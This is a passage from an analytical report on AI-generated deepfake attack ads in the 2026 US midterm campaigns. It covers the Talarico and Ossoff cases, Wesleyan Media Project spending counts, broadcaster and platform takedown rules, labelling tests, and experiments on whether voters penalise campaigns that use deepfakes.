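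Between tweets, the fake Talarico admires his own writing with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, published by CNN, that there is no evidence Talarico ever said any of this. The Schumer video used real words with an invented delivery, but here the committee also invented some of the words.

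A source familiar with the committee's thinking repeated the first defence of the Schumer video almost exactly, telling Dale that the words were Talarico's and that the committee had merely visualised them "within all legal and ethical parameters". The source had no comment on the added remarks. Rodriguez said that Democrats were panicking at hearing Talarico's own words. Talarico's spokesman replied that Republicans were making deepfakes to mislead Texans because they were afraid of the candidate.

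The label was on screen for almost the whole video, but it was hard to see. It appeared for about three seconds near the start, became smaller and fainter for more than a minute while the fake Talarico spoke, and returned to its original size for the last five seconds. Farid, who examines such videos professionally, missed it on first viewing. He thought most people would not immediately recognise the video as fake. The Texas ban on deepfakes did not apply, because it covers only the month before an election.

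The criticism in October did not make the committee more cautious. Five months later it published a longer, more realistic video with more invented content, and it kept the small label. Dale reported that the NRSC, like others, saw little downside, because outrage and news coverage bring more attention to a video and its message. If that is right, R in the decision rule was negative for the committee, as it probably was for Kohls. The anonymous source claimed only that AI was a "consistently effective" way to highlight opponents' statements.

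### Singing, dancing and a crayon in a Bible

Republicans had already used AI against one another in Texas. During the Senate primary, state Attorney General Ken Paxton ran an ad showing a fake Senator John Cornyn happily dancing with Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. Small text at the end labeled the footage "satire that does not represent real events". Cornyn's campaign, without disclosing its use of AI, showed another rival, Wesley Hunt, holding a Pomeranian in invented scenes to suggest that Hunt was a mere show dog.

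Both are satire by the test suggested earlier. A viewer who knew that Cornyn had never danced with Crockett would still understand that Paxton was accusing him of being friendly with Democrats. The same is true of an ad in a Kentucky primary that showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

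Later attacks on Talarico mixed real and fabricated material in different proportions. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Trump, paid six figures for a campaign that showed Talarico in a dress singing a version of "Favorite Things" about transgender children. The lyrics were not his own words, so the only plausible defence is parody. That defence is reasonably good, since few viewers would believe that a Senate candidate had recorded the song, but the ad can still lead them to associate him with ridicule.

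Paxton's general election advertisement is harder to classify. It shows a fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon while delivering a monologue about God and gender. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, described the speech as fabricated. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* described it as based on real remarks, some reworded and some taken out of context. Both descriptions are fair, because most of the ideas came from Talarico but he never gave the speech.

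This kind of paraphrase undermines the "own words" defence more than an outright invention would. A fact-checker can show that Talarico never sang the song, but showing what is wrong with Paxton's monologue requires comparing each sentence with the original remark and explaining what changed, which few viewers will follow. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own, because voters on both sides distrust AI.

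### How the Wesleyan Media Project counted the ads

In 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, published running totals of ads that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI, whether or not the ads were deceptive.

| Count | Ads | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads without an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
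| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 52% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 69% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 73% |
| Final | | $187 million | 90% | | |

The first row comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and the second from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), and the final total from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project had found less than $50,000 for 2024.

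The researchers found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, and having staff flag suspicious footage for the team to confirm. AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising, supplied the spending estimates. The project warned each time that it was undercounting, because federal law requires no label and many uses of AI leave no visible trace. Its co-director Michael Franz said that the team caught obvious deepfakes, such as one in Maine where Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back, but missed subtler uses.

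The totals cover broadcast television, streaming television and online advertising. They exclude cloned voices on the radio and videos that a committee posted on its own account without paying to promote them, so some of the most controversial deepfakes may have contributed little or nothing to the $187 million. The figure also does not measure spending on deception, because an advertisement that used AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake would count in full. In late May, spending on AI advertisements was equivalent to only about 1 per cent of the nearly $2 billion that campaigns and groups had spent on congressional and governors' races.

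The search method could have produced part of the fall in the share of labelled advertisements. In May the team relied mainly on disclaimers and news reports, and its own coding had only just begun. Searching for disclaimers finds labelled advertisements first, and the coders would have added unlabelled ones as they caught up. This explains the fall between September and October less well, because coding was well under way by September. About 51 of the 164 advertisements had labels in September, and about 59 of the 220 did in October. On these rounded figures, only about 15 per cent of the advertisements added between the two counts carried a label. Either advertisers labelled less as the election approached or the coders got better at finding unlabelled advertisements.

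### Why most of the ads were Republican

The party gap is too large for the undercount to explain easily. By October the project had identified about 178 Republican advertisements and 26 Democratic ones. Even if it had missed no Republican advertisements, it would have to have missed about 150 Democratic ones for the totals to be equal. Republicans also accounted for 88 per cent of the spending.

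Travis Ridout, another co-director, attributed the gap to the two parties' views of AI. He told Rogelberg that campaigns worry about how their own supporters will react, and that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably because Trump has promoted the industry. This is R again, with the campaign's own voters as the relevant audience. If he is right, the gap would narrow if Republican voters turned against AI. There were signs that some had, as 63 per cent of them opposed building data centres in their area in a Gallup poll. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) added that the White House set the tone for the party with its stream of AI-generated posts.

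Some Democrats also used AI videos. Gavin Newsom, whose deepfake laws the courts had struck down, posted a fabricated video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes another in which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, fights Trump in a boxing ring. Most such videos were obviously fake. Crockett's campaign came closer to deception when it would not say directly whether the enormous crowd in one of her ads was AI-generated.

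The National Democratic Training Committee, which trains Democratic candidates, also offers a course that advises against fake videos of opponents on the grounds that they damage "democratic discourse and voter trust". The advice was based partly on principle and partly on an expectation that voters would reward restraint. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had taken the course.

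Polling for the consultants' own trade association seemed to support the bet. In a survey of 1,568 likely voters, 95 per cent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they had never said. About nine in ten called it completely unacceptable even with a disclosure. But the question does not cover the Schumer video, because Schumer had said the words in it. Voters may judge that case more leniently, and the "own words" defence is an attempt to get them to. It is also easier to tell a pollster that a tactic is unacceptable than to punish it, which may mean voting for the other party. Experiments are a better guide to whether voters do that.

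Kreps told Dale that once one campaign demonstrates a tactic, others adopt it rather than risk falling behind, an explanation that does not depend on either party's voters. The Texas and Kentucky primaries fit this explanation, since both sides used AI in each. The process resembles Sunstein's norm bandwagon, except that the growing number of participants weakens a norm instead of establishing one.

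### How Talarico answered

In response to Paxton's advertisement, Talarico pointed out that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation. "They are lying about a candidate in this race," he said. He also ran television advertisements to rebut the attacks. In one, he walks through a dim warehouse full of television sets playing the Republican material and denies its claims one by one. He says he doesn't need AI because the truth about Paxton "is bad enough". Another, which accused Paxton of selling off Texas for data centres, carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

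Newhouse, Romney's pollster, had said that a fact-check mattered only when an opponent put it into a television advertisement. Talarico did roughly this. To disown the fake Talarico, he had to show it to his own voters and spend time on denials that he could have spent on his programme. Ridout expected this problem, with candidates correcting falsehoods instead of promoting their own platforms.

Genuine quotations were easier to handle. When Senate Republicans circulated a real clip of Talarico comparing Christ to a deported immigrant, he reposted it with the words "I approve this message". His post outperformed theirs sixfold, according to Flugrath in The Bulwark. He could endorse the clip because he stood by what he had said, but a candidate who endorsed a deepfake that mixes real and invented sentences would also be endorsing the invented ones.

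### What the result can and cannot show

On 3 November 2026 Talarico beat Paxton in a state that usually elects Republicans, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Talarico had been the most heavily deepfaked candidate in the country, and Democrats had predicted that the AI advertisements would backfire. The national swing toward Democrats makes it impossible to tell whether voters penalized Republicans for using AI.

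Paxton's loss does not show whether the AI advertisements helped him, hurt him or made no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Republican in his position would win 52 per cent of the vote in an ordinary year, and that the national mood in 2026 cost every Republican five points. Paxton would lose with 47 per cent without the advertisements, with 49 if they gained him two points, and with 45 if they cost him two.

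The size of the defeat does not help much either, because nobody knows how Paxton would have done without the advertisements. The public mood was against his party. In Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), project co-director Erika Franklin Fowler described a public worried about the cost of living and a president with low approval. Paxton also had problems of his own, including his 2023 impeachment by the Texas House of Representatives, although the state Senate acquitted him. Advertising about government ethics reached its highest level in at least eight election cycles, driven mainly by Democrats, according to Wesleyan Media Project (2026). The election returns do not show whether voters turned against Paxton over ethics or over the crayon.

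Comparing Republicans who used AI with Republicans who did not would remove the effect of the swing if the swing was the same size everywhere. But campaigns do not choose their tactics at random. Outside groups spend most in close or threatened races, and a candidate who is falling behind may be more willing to take risks, so AI ads could coincide with poor results without causing them. Comparing the two parties would not work because so few of the ads were Democratic.

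In the May primaries, Paxton defeated Cornyn after portraying him as Crockett's dancing partner, and Massie lost his seat after the hotel advertisement. If the November results show that voters punished deepfakes, then by the same reasoning the primaries show that voters rewarded them, although Cornyn's campaign and Massie's supporters had used AI too.

It's also unclear whether a loss in Texas would have hurt the people who made the decisions. Paxton's campaign spent almost nothing on advertising between 8 and 27 September, while outside groups accounted for 82.5 per cent of the $112 million spent in the race. Outside sponsors spare the candidate some of the backlash, as Brooks and Murov found for earlier attacks, and they can move on to other races afterwards.

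After the election, strategists told NPR that they would keep using AI in their advertisements. The result gave them little reason to stop, because a strategist who had thought before November that the videos worked could blame the defeats on the national mood, and the vote counts could not disprove that.

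## What platforms and broadcasters did when asked to remove such ads

People who object to an advertisement can also ask the companies that carry it to remove it. In the United States, television stations must run a candidate's own advertisements uncut but may refuse an outside group's. Social media companies can set their own rules for both.

### Why stations must carry candidates' advertisements

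Under Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, a station that gives or sells airtime to one candidate must offer equal opportunities to the other candidates for that office. The station has "no power of censorship" over what the candidates broadcast. In 1971 Congress allowed the FCC to revoke the licence of a station that repeatedly denies reasonable access to candidates for federal office. A station can therefore refuse to sell time to any candidate for governor, but it can't turn away a candidate for the U.S. Senate.

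In 1956 A. C. Townley, an independent candidate for the Senate, used his equal time on WDAY, a North Dakota station, to accuse the Farmers Union of a communist plot. The union sued both Townley and the station. In *Farmers Educational & Cooperative Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a station may not cut libellous remarks from a candidate's broadcast. The Court therefore held that state libel law cannot make stations liable for such remarks, though the candidate can still be sued.

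The rule protects broadcasts that include the candidate's own voice or picture. The spoken approval that Congress required in 2002 normally meets this condition, so a requirement meant to embarrass candidates who run attack advertisements also helps guarantee that those advertisements air. A Texas station that received Ken Paxton's advertisement with the fake Talarico and the crayon would have had to run it uncut. Under the reasoning in *WDAY*, a state probably could not punish the station for doing so.

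Super PACs and other outside groups have no such right to airtime. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that broadcasters need not accept political advertisements from groups, and stations have no immunity when they do. A politician who sues over an outside group's advertisement must show that the station knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and a lawyer's letter setting out the facts makes this easier to prove. But stations have a financial reason to accept these advertisements. In August 2026 a federal appeals court overturned an FCC rule that had extended candidates' discounted rates to parties and super PACs. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), outside groups have to pay several times what candidates pay.

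### Two demands in 2026

In July 2026 the American Exceptionalism Institute, a Virginia nonprofit, ran an AI-made spoof of a drug commercial attacking Senator Marsha Blackburn, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Tennessee. The jingle claimed that painkiller makers had paid her to pass their bill. The group spent nearly $500,000 on airtime in the Nashville area, according to Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026).

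Blackburn's lawyer wrote to the group on 27 July, calling the advertisement defamatory. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reported that the letter gave the group 48 hours to take the advertisement down and demanded that it disclose its use of AI, as a new Tennessee law requires. The next day, Blackburn's spokesperson told Nashville Scene that Comcast, a cable operator, and Viamedia, which sells advertising time on cable, had pulled the advertisement.

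Neither company appears to have explained its decision, but the accusation of bribery probably mattered more than the missing label. Blackburn might well have lost a lawsuit, because a public official in Tennessee generally has to prove both malice and actual harm to reputation (Tennessee Firefly, 2026). Even if Comcast expected her to lose, it could have decided that one group's advertisement was not worth the trouble. Her lawyer also asked the local prosecutor to investigate under the disclosure law, and the prosecutor confirmed only that the letter had arrived.

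It is unclear what the group did next. The group had been running advertisements against Blackburn since about 10 June, according to News From The States, and reporters could not reach it for comment.

Jon Ossoff had less success. In September the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, ran deepfakes of him having beauty treatments to mock his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. The ads did not mention AI, and Georgia law did not require them to. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that Ossoff told C-SPAN the ad "should come down immediately". He also called on his opponent, Mike Collins, to condemn it.

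No station is known to have dropped the ad. By 15 September the super PAC had a follow-up mocking Ossoff's vanity, which Sam J. (2026) celebrated on the conservative site Twitchy in *He Feels Pretty! Jon Ossoff Wanted Ad About His 'Makeup Budget' GONE*. The super PAC may have planned the follow-up before Ossoff complained, but his complaint clearly did not deter the group.

The two cases differ mainly in what the advertisements alleged. Blackburn could say that the group had accused her of a crime. The Ossoff advertisements used invented pictures to show a reported expense, a facial, which few people would consider defamatory. He based his demand on the forgery itself, which gave stations no legal reason to act.

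Broadcasters were pulling outside groups' advertisements over disputed claims well before AI. 1819 News reported that WVTM, a Birmingham station, pulled a committee's advertisement accusing Alabama congressman Barry Moore of "stolen valor" after his campaign wrote to several outlets. In North Carolina, Cox Media Group pulled an NRSC advertisement about Cheri Beasley, a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Nothing suggests that either advertisement used AI. TheBlaze reported that Comcast, under its own guidelines, refused an advertisement by the anti-Trump Lincoln Project that attacked Rupert Murdoch.

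### Facebook's decision of 2019

In 2019 Facebook voluntarily adopted something like Section 315, which does not apply to social media. That September Facebook's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced that the company would not send politicians' posts or advertisements to its outside fact-checkers. He argued that Facebook should not referee political debates, and that voters should hear what politicians say and judge it for themselves. Politicians still had to obey the rules against inciting violence and misleading people about how to vote.

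Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, added in October that private companies should not censor politicians in a democracy. He said that money was not the motive, because political advertisements would bring in less than half a per cent of the following year's revenue. When Joe Biden's campaign asked Facebook to remove a Trump advertisement that made false claims about Biden and Ukraine, Facebook kept it and replied that political speech in a mature democracy with a free press was already the most scrutinised speech there was. CNN refused to run the advertisement.

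Critics soon tested the policy. Elizabeth Warren, then seeking the Democratic nomination, ran a Facebook advertisement that announced Zuckerberg had endorsed Trump and admitted a few lines later that this was false. Adriel Hampton, a Californian activist, belonged to a political committee that made a cheapfake in which the Republican senator Lindsey Graham appeared to support the Green New Deal. Facebook removed it because the exemption covered politicians but not committees. Hampton then registered as a candidate for governor to qualify for the exemption, but Facebook refused to treat him as a candidate.

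The episode showed that anyone could try to exploit Facebook's fact-checking exemption for politicians by registering as a candidate. In February 2020, Fortune reported, Zuckerberg called for government rules on political advertising, which would have relieved Facebook of such decisions. Congress did not write such rules. In 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended its American fact-checking programme, which made the exemption unnecessary there.

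### What Google and Meta require

Google and Meta ask political advertisers to disclose synthetic media and do not ban it. Google's rule, which dates from November 2023, covers realistic-looking people and events, including ads that make someone appear to say or do something they never did, as Roth reported for The Verge. Since 2024 Google has generated some of the disclosure notices itself when an advertiser declares that it used AI. In *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026), Google told election advertisers to keep ticking a box marked "Altered or synthetic content". Meta has required a similar declaration since January 2024.

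An advertiser who discloses its use of AI has complied with the disclosure rules, whatever the advertisement shows. The super PAC Front Line Action disclosed its use of AI both on screen and aloud in an advertisement that shows Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Solender reported that the group defended the advertisement as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements".

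Advertisers who do not declare their use of AI may never be challenged. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta's systems miss 92.3 per cent of political advertisements that their publishers have not declared as political. The AI declaration is a later step, but it also depends on the advertiser's honesty. Outsiders cannot easily check compliance either. Researchers writing for Brookings had to search Meta's and Google's advertising archives by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the exported data left it out.

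These rules apply only to paid advertisements, and the best-known political deepfakes first appeared as ordinary posts. Meta used to remove some of these posts. According to States United's *Social Media Policies*, Meta's rule applied to AI-made video likely to convince viewers that a person "said words that they did not actually say", with an exception for parody. The rule would have covered the fake Ossoff in Collins's video, but the NRSC could have defended its Schumer video by arguing that he did say the words. In 2024 Meta began labelling most such material instead of removing it.

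### X and the Schumer video

X has a rule that could have applied to the Schumer video. Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), published shortly before the company became X, prohibits media that has been deceptively altered or shared and is likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues or comparable harm. X can remove such posts, label them or limit their reach.

X had neither removed nor labelled the deepfake video of Chuck Schumer when *Senate Republicans deepfaked Chuck Schumer, and X hasn't taken it down* appeared. It does not seem to have given a reason. X could argue that the video was not deceptively shared because the committee had labelled it, but that would be generous, since the label was small and easy to miss. YouTube also left the video up but, as NPR noted, added a notice that "sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated".

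In 2024 X told Senator Mark Warner that it would put visible labels on manipulated media "debunked by a credible source". This promise fits covert fakes better than open misuse. That July the advocacy group Public Citizen asked X, in its *Letter to Elon Musk and X*, to remove or "robustly label" the Harris parody. X's owner, Elon Musk, had reposted the video, and X left it up. Users can add corrections through Community Notes, as they later did under an altered arrest photograph from the White House, but X does not write or order these notes.

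X first required AI disclosure in March 2026, and only from paid creators posting videos of armed conflict, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. It has since given all users an optional AI label.

### How often platforms label AI-made media

In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested how well four services detect AI-made media (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They used ten popular tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded 17 files, sending only the eight videos to YouTube, and checked a day later for automatic labels.

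| Service | Must users label realistic AI media? | Test uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Video and audio, but not images | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | Yes | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | Yes | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | No | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks identifying them as AI-made, so most of the files the services missed would not have been hard to detect. The services often ignored marks from other companies' tools, and they removed many marks during upload, which makes the files harder to identify when someone posts them elsewhere.

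The team also had experts examine 500 public posts on subjects such as war, floods and Trump. Platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The study used a broad European definition that includes realistic scenes of invented people, so the figure is not limited to political deepfakes.

Earlier tests produced lower figures. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made items on five services, not including X, and the services labelled 169 of them. In a smaller repeat in 2026, Instagram labelled 14 per cent. Instagram may have improved since, but the two teams used different tools and few files, so the gap between 14 and 82 per cent is not a reliable measure of progress.

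Disclosure seems to be worse on American campaign posts. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran an AI detector on images that candidates had posted on X between 2023 and 2025. They reviewed 505 posts with flagged images and found no disclosure by the candidate or X in any of them. Some of those images may have been genuine, since the detector wrongly flagged about one in ten of 170 real images in a trial. Many of the others were probably harmless artwork that no rule required anyone to label.

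Of the paid AI advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified by September 2026, 69 per cent were unlabelled, and these accounted for 78 per cent of the spending. Expensive advertisements were thus less likely than cheap ones to have a visible notice of AI use.

Viewers may not see a label even when an ad has one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) found that people watching Collins's fake Ossoff video on a phone saw the notice only after they opened the video to full screen and tapped away the caption. A column in the same newspaper described an NRSC ad that used AI news presenters to attack Ossoff. The committee labelled the ad in the video and in the press release, but a Newsmax story about it the next day omitted the label.

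### Should platforms leave political deepfakes up?

The platforms have good reason not to judge whether politicians tell the truth. They would make many mistakes, and the losing side would blame each one on bias. After Cox dropped the Beasley advertisement, the NRSC published donations to Democrats by Cox's general counsel, a former law partner of a prominent Democratic lawyer. A platform that removed one party's videos in the last week of a campaign would face the same attack on a much larger scale. It might also remove satire by mistake.

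Clegg's argument is weak here because it concerns what politicians say themselves. A false claim in a candidate's own voice tells voters something about that candidate. A realistic deepfake makes the opponent appear to say it, so viewers who do not know it is fake learn something untrue about the opponent. Leaving such a video up without a visible label does not help voters hear from politicians.

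Unlike broadcasters, platforms also cannot say the law prevented them from acting. Stations received immunity because the law forbade them to edit candidates' ads. Section 230 gives platforms immunity for users' posts and lets them remove or label posts as they choose. X and Meta chose restraint, perhaps for good reasons.

A prominent label would answer most of the objections on both sides, because it would not silence the politician or require the platform to decide what is true. It would help least with an ad like the one about El-Sayed, which smears its target even with a spoken disclosure. Critics who want such ads removed need a stronger argument than the risk that viewers might think they are real.

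### How sponsors responded to enforcement

A sponsor whose advertisement is removed usually loses little except exposure. It does not normally pay for airtime it does not receive, and it can spend the money on another advertisement. It may even benefit from the dispute. In 2020 Trump's campaign told stations that they could lose their licences if they kept running an advertisement by Priorities USA, a Democratic super PAC. The super PAC's chairman called the letter a big boon, according to Next TV's *Trump Campaign Tells TV Stations to Pull PAC Ad*.

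Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), an audit of the 2026 Hungarian election, found that Meta usually acted on reports of political advertisements within a day. But after one removal, the campaign resumed from a page created overnight, and Meta did not connect the new page to the earlier campaign.

Complaints to election regulators brought no quick change either. In August 2026, New York Democrats accused Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, of breaking the state's disclosure law. A month later, Goldin described a Blakeman video that showed fake versions of Kathy Hochul and Mamdani strolling through a park and still did not mention AI. In Michigan, News From The States (2026) reported that a supporter of the congressional candidate Bridget Brink had complained about an unlabelled super PAC advertisement on broadcast television. Gueorguieva and her co-authors found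 no overall link between state AI laws and how much AI material candidates produced. Federal candidates in states with such laws used slightly less of it, but the researchers caution that the laws may not be the reason.

No sponsor is known to have edited or withdrawn an AI-made ad in 2025 or 2026 because a platform enforced its rules. Cuomo's campaign deleted its video about Mamdani without waiting for a platform to act. The only clear case of a carrier taking an AI-made ad off the air after a complaint is Blackburn's, in which Comcast dropped an outside group's ad after a complaint alleging defamation. Comcast could not lawfully have dropped the ad for its content if a rival candidate had paid for it and appeared in it.

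## Do voters punish campaigns that use deepfakes?

In 2024, many people who worked on American campaigns believed that voters would punish a candidate for publishing a deepfake. Tim Harper, who studies elections at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology policy nonprofit, thinks this belief was the main restraint on harmful uses of AI that year. In the decision rule, a campaign that held this belief would expect a large R, and might drop the idea of using a deepfake before considering how a platform or court would respond.

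The evidence comes from 20 interviews that Jackson and Harper (2025) conducted for *Promise and Peril*, ten before the November 2024 election and ten after it. They spoke to political consultants from both parties, sellers of AI campaign software and people in the technology industry. They noted that most of the misuse that year did not come from campaigns.

Interviews like these show the reasons consultants give, but not how many campaigns considered a deepfake and dropped the idea. Consultants also have some interest in presenting caution as respect for voters. CDT (2025) wrote in its newsletter that AI companies' own policies had also helped to prevent misuse. OpenAI, for example, suspended chatbots that imitated two presidential candidates, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., although Kennedy's returned with a different supplier.

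By late 2025 Harper thought the belief was "crumbling", according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). He pointed to AI-made videos from President Trump and the White House that mocked protesters and opponents, which only some people condemned. His colleague Isabel Linzer told PolitiFact that Trump's use of the technology was "a really normalizing force". Harper said the norm was eroding in both parties.

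Fear of a penalty can restrain politicians even if the penalty isn't real, which may be how Nyhan and Reifler's letters worked on state legislators. But the restraint can disappear once somebody breaks the rule and nothing happens, so it matters whether voters actually punish campaigns that use deepfakes.

### Three studies of American voters

The most direct evidence comes from three studies that Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke ran in the spring and early summer of 2024 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026). They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

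In April they surveyed 1,199 people, chosen to resemble the American electorate in age, gender, region and education. Each person read short descriptions of nine of 15 ways in which campaigns use AI. Five of the 15 involved deception, five reaching voters and five running the campaign. People rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that each use worried them and that it "is not how political campaigns should act". The table shows the share who chose a point above the middle of the scale for some of the 15 uses.

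| Use of AI | Worried by it | Not how campaigns should act |
|---|---|---|
| Fake social media posts from invented supporters | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfakes that make an opponent look bad | 72% | 68% |
| Deepfakes that make the campaign's own candidate look good | 72% | 69% |
| Robocalls that pose as the candidate or a volunteer | 69% | 64% |
| Advertisements tailored to each viewer | 64% | 58% |
| Funny or fantastical pictures of the candidate | 56% | 57% |
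| Writing emails, speeches and policy documents | 63% | 55% |
| Planning which doors volunteers should knock on | 50% | 48% |

People objected most to deceptive uses of AI, but they disliked nearly all uses. More than half disapproved of a campaign using AI to write its emails, and disapproval was only 13 points higher for attacking an opponent with a deepfake. If voters withheld support over every use of AI they dislike, hardly any campaign could use it.

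The second study was an experiment in June 2024 with 1,985 people. One group read that candidates of all parties were using AI to make videos of opponents saying controversial things or behaving badly, and that these videos were "pure fiction". A second group read about using AI to run campaigns, a third read about using it to reach voters, and a fourth read nothing. On seven-point scales, people who read about the fake videos scored 0.74 points higher on worry than those who read nothing, and 0.65 points higher on the belief that campaigns should not use AI. Their opinions of the parties and of the fairness of elections did not differ significantly.

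Because that text blamed every party, readers had no particular offender to punish. In the third study, each text blamed only one party. Of the 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents who took part, some read that Democratic candidates were making such videos, others read that Republican candidates were, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated both parties from 1 (very unfavourable) to 7 (very favourable).

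Democrats and Republicans both objected more strongly to the use of AI after reading about their own party's videos, but neither they, their opponents, nor independents rated the party significantly lower. Jungherr and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which can show whether an effect is small enough to disregard and not merely too uncertain to detect. These ruled out a substantial shift in any group.

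Reading about the fake videos did make people want stricter control of AI. In the second study, 38 per cent of those who had read about the videos supported an immediate pause in the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29 per cent of those who had read nothing. Those who had read about the videos also wanted tighter rules on AI in elections. In the third study, Democrats became more likely to support a pause whichever party they had read about.

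If these results hold outside the experiment, a campaign that makes a deepfake keeps any benefit, while AI companies and other campaigns bear much of the public's anger. In the decision rule, disapproval does not change R but may eventually raise L for everyone. Jungherr and colleagues do not assume that the law will follow public opinion. They cite gun control, where strong public concern has not produced legislation.

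### How far the result reaches

Reading that a party makes fake videos is different from watching one. The preprint (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke 2025) prints the texts in full, and each is a single paragraph that names no candidate and describes no particular video. An actual clip might anger people more, especially if news programmes replayed it for a week. It might also anger them less, because the text told readers plainly that the videos were false and which party made them, while somebody scrolling past the Schumer video could easily miss the label and not realise the video was fake. The text also called the videos "frequently captivating", which may have softened the reaction.

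Opinions of a party also change slowly. In the third study, opponents had little room to lower their rating of the offending party. On a scale from 1 (lowest) to 7, Democrats gave the Republican Party an average of 1.95, and Republicans gave the Democratic Party 2.45. Supporters, who rated their own party at about 5.3 or 5.4, had more room, as did independents, who gave the Democrats 3.33 and the Republicans 2.77.

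A more serious limit is that a penalty too small for a survey to detect could still decide an election. The third study had about 495 people in each group, and the published figures suggest that it could reliably detect a shift of about a quarter of a point. If one independent in a hundred turned completely against a party over a deepfake, dropping from 5 to 1 on the scale, and the other 99 did not care, the average would fall by 0.04 points, far too little to detect. Those voters could change the winner in a race with a margin of half a percentage point.

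Voters' opinion of a party is also different from their vote for a candidate. A Republican could decide that one senator's campaign had gone too far and vote against that senator without thinking less of the party. This matters most in primaries, where voters can switch easily because every candidate belongs to the same party. In a general election, voting against the senator would help the other party, so the third study is probably a better guide there.

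The interviews for the studies ended 16 months before the Schumer video. Voters have since seen many more political deepfakes, which could have made them angrier about the practice or more used to it. Jungherr and colleagues warn that their studies measured a single exposure, and that repeated violations without consequences might slowly weaken confidence in elections even if one violation does not.

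### What a disclosure label costs

Experiments on disclosure labels do find a penalty. A team led by Scott Brennen at New York University showed people advertisements for invented candidates in invented county commission races, set in real districts. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, about 1,000 people took part. Some advertisements carried the label Michigan requires, which says the video has been "manipulated" and depicts speech or conduct that did not occur. Others carried Florida's label, which says the video was made wholly or partly with generative AI, and the rest had no label.

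Brennen described the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). People who saw a label rated the candidate behind the advertisement as less appealing and less trustworthy. The effect was small, partly because many viewers did not notice the label, and it came from people judging candidates of their own party or of no party. Brennen suggests that people already thought so badly of the other party's candidates that their ratings could not fall further. In the third study by Jungherr and colleagues, partisans gave the opposing party low scores, which fits this explanation.

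The team had not predicted the result for attack advertisements. Without a label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. With a label, they rated the attacker lower, but their opinion of the target stayed the same, so the label did not repair the damage from the attack.

A candidate who pays for a labelled attack may lose a little support, but a super PAC is not on the ballot, so it has no rating to lose. If the New York result carries over, its attack would hurt the target as much as it would without a label. Brooks and Murov found that outside groups also have this advantage in ordinary attack advertisements, and a label seems to increase it.

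The two sets of experiments may have produced different results because of what people were judging. Nobody had heard of the invented county candidates, so a label was one of the few things a viewer knew about them, whereas almost every American has a settled view of the two national parties. If so, deepfakes should be riskier for a newcomer running for local office than for a well-known Senate candidate, but no experiment appears to have compared the two directly.

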